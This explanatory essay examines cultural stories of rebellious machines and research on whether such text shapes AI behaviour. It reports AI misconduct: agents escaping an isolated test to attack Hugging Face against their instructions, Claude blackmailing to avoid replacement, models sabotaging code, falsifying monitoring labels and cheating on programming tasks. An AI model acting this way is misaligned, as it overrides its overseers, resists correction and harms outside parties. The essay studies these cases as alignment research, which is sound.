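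If a machine has interests of its own, people should give it some form of freedom or not make it at all. If it has none, it isn't enslaved, though readers may still learn something from the story about people who dream of perfect servants. Hinton has argued that present AI systems may already have subjective experiences, which other researchers dispute. He has also wondered whether more intelligent machines might deserve rights.

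That is hard to reconcile with Hinton's own proposal. He wants AI systems to care more about us than about themselves. If they can have experiences, a critic could call this the most complete slavery imaginable, since the slave would never want to leave. Hinton might reply that we don't call a devoted mother a slave. But no company designed her devotion for its own benefit, as an AI company might design an AI's.

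The comparison with slavery can also mislead about the danger. Enslaved people wanted to be free, but an AI system could get out of control without wanting freedom, and could still be dangerous if it were given rights.

### Phaethon and the missing institution

The historian Yuval Noah Harari begins *Nexus* (2024) with two cautionary tales and then explains why they are poor guides to AI. They are Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice and the Greek myth of Phaethon, a boy who learns that his father is the Sun and insists on driving the sun's chariot for a day. Phaethon can't control the horses, the earth begins to burn, and Zeus kills him with a thunderbolt.

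Harari objects that in both tales somebody more powerful stops the disaster, and that nobody will do this for us. He also thinks the tales are wrong about where human power comes from. They blame one person's pride, but people become powerful by cooperating in large numbers, and a large network can use its power badly even if its members are no worse than anyone else. So he looks for the remedy in institutions that can find and correct their own mistakes.

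Phaethon made neither the chariot nor the horses, so his story isn't really about a created being. But his rashness isn't the only fault in it. In Ovid's version, the Sun swears to give his son whatever he asks for, realises at once that the request will kill the boy, and begs him to choose something else, but hands over the reins because he has given his word. A reader looking for an institutional failure could start with the Sun, who was responsible for the chariot and let an untrained driver take it.

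The newsletter Strange and Wondrous argues, much as Harari does, that the lone genius, like the lone gunman, usually has people and structures behind him that make his actions possible. This is a useful correction to *Frankenstein*, but when hundreds of people have each contributed a little, each can blame the others. The commercial director in *R.U.R.* does this when he says that demand determined how many robots the company made.

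### Does the runaway creature hide the company?

Hamilton rewrites *Frankenstein* to show what he thinks Latour has left out. Victor is now only a nervous assistant, and the true maker is Victor's chemistry teacher, Professor Waldman, who doesn't run away. Waldman is delighted with the monster, sends it out on a rampage and has more made. Hamilton argues that "the enemy is not Frankenfoods but Monsanto, not oil but Exxon", so telling people to love the monster does little good while Waldman gives it orders.

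The Oxford researcher Radanliev (2026) makes a similar objection about AI in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*. He asks what authority people give to artificial beings such as Talos and the golem, how anyone can override them, and how they fail. He concludes that the ethical risk of AI comes from people shifting their responsibility onto machines, not from the machines' autonomy. On his account, an AI system can act towards a goal but can't be morally responsible, because it doesn't understand right and wrong. Talos, for example, can't tell a pirate from a trader or a refugee, so if he sinks a refugee's boat, the blame belongs to whoever told him to throw rocks at every ship.

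His choice of stories makes the conclusion easier to reach. He leaves out *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.*, in which the makers lose control for good. He assigns both to a later tradition with different themes. Human choices and machine autonomy can also both be part of the explanation. A company may be wrong to release a system precisely because the system will act in ways nobody can predict.

The political theorist Langdon Winner tried to account for both in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), which ends with a chapter on *Frankenstein*. He describes how organisations adjust their aims to suit the large technical systems they run, which he calls reverse adaptation. These organisations influence the officials who are supposed to regulate them, look for missions that match their equipment, and encourage the needs that they exist to serve. Winner doesn't claim that machines have wills. People make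 all of these decisions, yet the result may be something that none of them would have chosen. On this account, there may be neither a rebellious machine nor a single person to blame.

Fear of an escaping creature doesn't always benefit the companies either. At Ai4 in August 2026, Andrew Ng, a former head of Google Brain, accused leading AI companies of spreading fear to get laws against freely available models. Hinton accused the industry of spending heavily to persuade people that regulation is a brake, when he thinks it is more like a steering wheel. Buntz (2026), in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*, quotes both men. Hinton talks about machines escaping more than almost anyone, but he evidently still notices who makes the decisions. In the same discussion, he said that we can't leave regulation to "people like Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg".

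### Responsible for what got away

The law has long held people liable for other hazards that escape their control, though a company might like people to think that nobody is to blame if its AI system does. In the English case of *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir. The water burst into old mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The owner had not been careless himself and could hardly have stopped the water once it escaped, but he had to pay. The case established the rule that a person who keeps something on their land that is likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril".

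English law takes a similar view of dangerous animals. Hinton has compared AI to a tiger cub, and the keeper of a tiger normally has to pay for the harm it does, however careful the keeper was. But being liable doesn't give the keeper control of a tiger that has escaped. The police still need to know where it is and what will stop it, and saying that responsibility is wholly human doesn't answer either question.

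These rules may not carry over to AI. Around the start of 2026, Swissinfo reported that courts had not yet decided who was liable when chatbots were accused of encouraging suicide. In the same report, the literary scholar Sarah Marsh asked whether someone harmed by a chatbot has been hurt by the chatbot, the company that made it, or themselves. Compensation also comes too late for the worst cases, and no company can pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns. A rule about who pays would therefore need to be combined with rules about what developers must do beforehand.

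### Four explanations of one attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test that was meant to be isolated. Ajker Patrika, relaying Hinton's interview with The Guardian, reports that some people in the technology world saw the attack as a sign of worse to come, while others said the systems were only following instructions and accused the first group of treating software like people. The agents' instructions ruled out the methods they used, so the claim that they were only following instructions can't be right, whether or not they had anything like a human mind.

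Someone who thinks the maker overreached can say that OpenAI should never have built agents capable of such an attack, and not building them would have prevented it. But developers run tests like this one partly to find out how dangerous a system is, and a laboratory that stopped testing while it or its rivals kept building would only know less about the danger.

Neglect explains more of what happened. The agents' messages had already caused an outage a week before the attack, and a maker who followed consequences all the way, as Latour asks, would have wanted to know why. Still, the agents lacked supervision rather than affection. Many of them joined the attack to help the other agents, so they already behaved as if they cared about someone. The instinct Hinton proposes would have protected Hugging Face only if it had extended to strangers outside the test.

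The agents didn't ask for freedom or complain about their work, and giving them rights would not have made Hugging Face any safer. The comparison with slavery does draw attention to the company's demand for an agent that could break into software but would obey limits on where it did so.

The institutional answer explains the most. One group of people wrote a test that included impossible tasks, and another ran it in an environment that leaked. Neither mistake required an arrogant genius. But with the same mistakes, ordinary software would probably have failed the impossible tasks and stopped. These agents looked for another way to pass, and the company's role alone doesn't explain why.

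## Do stories of rebellion change what people think and how AI models behave?

Stories and warnings about rebellious machines can probably change both what people think and how AI models behave, but researchers have tested only parts of this idea. Headlines about an AI catastrophe make people worry more about one. Text about how AI systems behave can greatly change small AI models' answers to ethical questions. Nobody has shown that fiction made a particular AI system misbehave, though Anthropic thinks it probably did.

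### Films, headlines and public opinion

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own, call them "killer robots". In a 2018 survey experiment that they describe on Good Authority, a politics website, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter studied whether science fiction affects opinion about banning these weapons. Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to the weapons. People who already distrust armed machines may choose to watch such films, so this doesn't show that the films changed anyone's mind.

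The experimental part of the survey gives better evidence about cause. The survey reminded some respondents of science fiction before asking about weapons, and among them the link between watching the films and opposing the weapons was about twice as strong. The reminder apparently led people to draw on what they had seen, but the experiment can't show that the films formed their opinions in the first place.

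In earlier survey work, Carpenter had found that people were as likely to support the campaign under the name "killer robots" as under a neutral description. She concluded that people are frightened by the weapons rather than the label, though a two-word phrase exposes them to very little fiction.

The psychologist Markus Appel and his colleagues tested a much longer exposure, showing some people a full-length film with a humanlike robot in a main role and others a different film. Those who saw the robot came away with a clearer idea of what such robots are. This was associated with a stronger feeling that the robots were relevant to their own lives and a more welcoming attitude towards them. A story about a machine can therefore change how people see such machines without making them afraid.

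Surveys give a broader picture but weaker evidence about cause. For *Scary Robots* (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal questioned a representative sample of more than 1,000 people in the UK about eight common stories of what AI will do, four hopeful and four fearful. A quarter of them thought AI meant robots. The stories about automation were the most familiar, followed by the one in which AI becomes more powerful than people. Only two stories, one about AI making life easier and one about AI making it longer, excited people more than they worried them.

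The survey shows that many people know the story of machines gaining power over us and dislike it. They might have got it from films, the news or their own thinking, and a single survey isn't enough to tell which.

A third line of work tests Falk's complaint that fear of superintelligence distracts people from the harm that ordinary software does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments in which a total of 10,800 participants saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms, or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. In every case, participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

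Because people were randomly assigned headlines, this is good evidence of cause and effect. But it covers only what people say soon after reading a headline, and can't show whether years of warnings affect which problems newspapers cover or governments pay to solve. Hoes words her claim carefully in the University of Zurich press release, saying that talk of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

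Hoes was less careful on social media, where she called the long-term worry "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects strongly to the phrase but accepts the finding. The post argues that any bias Hoes had would have been against the people her result helps.

Worry doesn't necessarily lead to action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to produce lasting public pressure because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't imagine how the story involves them. They report that people become more concerned when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of them work for campaigning organisations and want messages that mobilise people, so it would be useful for someone with less at stake to test these claims.

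The style of a warning may also put people off. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, complains in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that some of the least sensible people dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024, using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable. He offers no measurements to support this impression, but it is compatible with the experiments, since a headline can worry one reader and irritate another.

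### How a model could learn a part from stories

Text about AI now reaches AI models as well as people, because developers train models on it. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict how a text continues. Predicting stories well requires inferring what the characters want. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave a model the beginning of a story in which Linda asks an old colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. In the model's continuation, David writes her a lukewarm reference.

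A model at this stage can continue a president's speech or a scene with a villain, but it isn't yet a chatbot. Developers turn it into one by giving it a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and having it write the Assistant's lines. Further training, called post-training, then rewards helpful and harmless lines. Marks and colleagues think that the model is still writing a character after post-training, and that users mostly interact with that character.

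If they are right, what people have written about AI could affect how the character behaves. The model has learned that the Assistant is an AI, and in much fiction an AI deceives or fights its makers. Post-training makes the character behave better in the situations it covers, but in other situations the character may still act as AI characters usually do.

Experimental evidence supports part of the link between stories and AI behavior, by showing that training a model on descriptions of an AI can change how it plays that AI. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." They never gave it an example of Pangolin doing so, but when they told it to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German.

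Marks and colleagues also describe a model apparently borrowing a stock character. They asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants and wrote the start of its private reasoning, which mentioned being careful not to reveal a secret goal. Claude continued with "making paperclips". A machine that turns the world into paperclips is a standard example in writing about AI risk, and Claude's post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in them. But Claude had to supply a secret goal because the researchers had already written that there was one. The test shows which villain Claude drew on to do so, and gives no reason to think that it wanted paperclips.

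In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025), Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that a powerful model that learns to predict blog posts about powerful models with bad goals becomes more likely to adopt such goals. He called this self-fulfilling misalignment. He also argued that text about how people monitor AI systems could make a model better at evading the monitoring. He wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models and try remedies on small ones, and then a large developer to use whatever worked.

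One reader suggested training a small, finished model on gloomy documents to see whether it got worse. Someone replied under the post that fairly similar evidence already existed, and asked for a harder test: scattering such text through the pretraining data. Turner was cautious about the idea, calling it still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

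### Changing what models read

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, carried out the harder test. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, which is very small by current standards. Each model got 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general web text and then 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. The models differed in what they read about AI:

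- One read the ordinary text.
- One read the same text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI, along with evil machines such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The filter caught about 9 per cent of the web text, and other web text took its place.
- One read the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of invented documents in which AI systems behave badly.
- One read the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of invented documents in which AI systems behave well.

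AI models wrote the invented documents, which number nearly 15 million and include news articles, research papers, science fiction passages and film summaries.

Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles and textbooks about AI safety. The invented documents described situations like those in the article questions. The textbook questions had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect spread to situations the documents didn't cover. Each question appeared in eight formats because the models were sensitive to wording.

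The last column of the table gives the results after the same post-training for every model. All the figures show how often a model chose the bad option:

| What the model read about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% | 27% |
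| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 13% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect. They cut bad choices on the article questions from 45 to 9 per cent, and the improvement extended to the textbook questions and mostly survived post-training. Part of the fall on the article questions may come from the model simply learning the answers, since thousands of documents described the right choice in situations like each one. The improvement on the textbook questions is harder to explain that way, although they concern the same kinds of danger.

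The bad examples had surprisingly little effect, raising bad choices by six points on the article questions and not at all on the others. Choosing at random would give 50 per cent, so 51 per cent is hardly a leaning towards rebellion. After post-training, the model trained on bad examples even did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct.

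Timing changed the result. When the researchers added about a tenth as much text about bad AI, but only at the end of pretraining, the model chose the bad option 73.5 per cent of the time. After post-training it still did so 46 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for the ordinary model. This is the clearest sign in the study that text about bad AI can leave a model worse. But to get this effect, a developer would have to collect such text and add it last, whereas old novels and films are scattered through the ordinary data.

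The study has other limits. The models chose between two written options. They were too small to work for hours with real tools, which is much harder. The post-training left out several methods that leading developers use. Training each model took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip, so Tice and colleagues couldn't repeat it to see how much the results vary by chance.

For the old stories, the study's most important limitation is that it doesn't separate fiction from other writing about AI. The filter removed ordinary discussion of AI as well as fictional villains, so removing either could have caused the fall from 45 to 31 per cent.

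### Did science fiction teach Claude to blackmail?

Amodei raised the possibility before his company said it had evidence. *Soup of numbers and operations*, by cyanbane, reprints a passage of his essay in which he writes that stories of AI rebelling could "inadvertently shape" what models expect of themselves and so lead them to rebel. His other examples of what might go wrong include a model deciding that people deserve to die for eating animals, or that it is in a video game which it wins by killing everyone.

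In posts on 8 May 2026, which Dataconomy reproduces, Anthropic said it believed that Claude's blackmail in tests where the model faced replacement originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". It added that its post-training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better. Euronews (2026) compared Claude to someone who identifies a little too strongly with a character in a book.

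In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded Claude's behaviour in the blackmail test or had merely failed to prevent it. They favour the second explanation. Claude's safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of conversations, while in the test it worked alone as an agent with access to email. They think Claude treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. They write that it "most likely" learned this pattern from science fiction.

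Two experiments support this. The first changed the AI's name in a test that tempted it to sabotage cancer research. The model behaved considerably worse under other names than as Claude, as if its safety training were tied partly to the Claude character. However, it still behaved badly quite often as Claude.

In the second, they trained models on invented stories about AI systems that behave admirably. None of the stories was designed to address blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. The stories explained why the AI acted as it did, and some showed it setting boundaries or handling self-criticism calmly. In one experiment, training on the stories together with documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Adding about 12,000 of the stories to the documents cut bad behaviour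 to between a third and three quarters of its level with the documents alone.

These results show that stories can improve a model, but not that other stories had made it worse. Another remedy in the same study was a small set of conversations, with no stories about AI, in which a user has an ethical problem and Claude gives thoughtful advice. It reduced bad behaviour in three tests from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent.

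Claude could also have learned to blackmail by imitating people, who blackmail one another in many novels and news reports. Or it could have worked out the idea for itself. In one transcript that Kutasov and colleagues print, the model reasons that it can't pursue its assigned goal after being shut down, and that an employee's affair gives it a way to prevent the shutdown. Anything that can plan might reason this way, including a rebellious computer in a film.

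To find out whether the stories caused the blackmail, Anthropic would have to train a comparable model without them and test whether it still resorted to blackmail, which Kutasov and colleagues did not do. Silicon Canals (2026) first reported fiction as the proven cause, but corrected its article in October to call this the researchers' preferred hypothesis. The corrected article adds that nobody has a factual basis for blaming the novelists. It also warns against reading too much into the fall in Claude's blackmail rate, from as high as 96 per cent in one test to zero, because newer models' pretraining data may have included descriptions of the test.

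Tice and colleagues had much less success with fiction. They tried old novels rewritten to include a loyal AI, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, and stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. Both worked far less well than documents about AI systems making dangerous decisions. The researchers suspect that the novels contained too much scenery and plot, and that the small models they used couldn't apply a lesson from a story like *Huckleberry Finn* to a question about deceiving developers. Anthropic's models are larger and its stories describe the character's reasons at length, which may explain the difference in results, but nobody has compared the two sets of stories directly.

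### A warning that might help cause the harm

A warning about AI, unlike one about floods, might help cause what its author feared by ending up in the training data of the AI it warns about. The closest parallel among the old stories is Cronos, whose attempt to escape a prophecy gave Zeus a good reason to fulfil it.

Text about AI clearly changes how small models answer questions, and Anthropic's experiments suggest that it also affects what larger models do in tests. There is very little evidence that fiction by itself has a harmful effect, and none that a story has caused harm outside a test.

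A single author has little to worry about in any case. The Tice study mixed about 5.5 billion tokens of invented documents about bad AI throughout pretraining, and this barely made the model worse. That is equal to some 42,000 novels, if a novel has about 130,000 tokens. Larger models are trained on far more text, so one book is an even smaller part of it. However, Tice and colleagues say nobody knows whether changing a larger model's behaviour takes more such text or only the same amount.

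Keeping quiet for the sake of the models would also do harm, because engineers and legislators need to read about how AI could go wrong. In the LessWrong discussion of Turner's post, one commenter expects people to use his idea as an easy way to blame "silly doomers" for the danger they describe. Another thinks site owners should at least try to keep such discussions away from the programs that collect training data, but admits that no method is foolproof.

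Developers are in a better position to act, since they choose a model's training data. They can filter out stories of rebellion, but the experiments give more support to adding examples of AIs behaving well. A model trained without any stories of AIs tempted to deceive people may also not have learned how to respond when it has the chance to deceive someone. Many of the documents Tice and colleagues added describe an AI that considers the bad option and rejects it. Filtering may still make sense for detailed accounts of how developers monitor their systems, which a misbehaving model could use. Adding the good examples did lower average scores on tests of general ability, but only by two to four points.

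Neither remedy deals with behaviour that a model learns from reward, such as exploiting a scoring bug. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to prevent this. In July 2026, two months after their post, Anthropic published case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, helped with fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring AI.

Stories and rewards may also together shape how a model behaves. When researchers trained models to cheat on programming tasks, some of the models later expressed a desire for world domination, perhaps because a character who cheats is more likely to be a villain. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* describes asking the model to cheat as an odd but useful remedy. Cheating on request doesn't suggest a bad character, just as a child doesn't become a bully by playing one in a school play. The talk of world domination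 stopped, although the model had still practised cheating.
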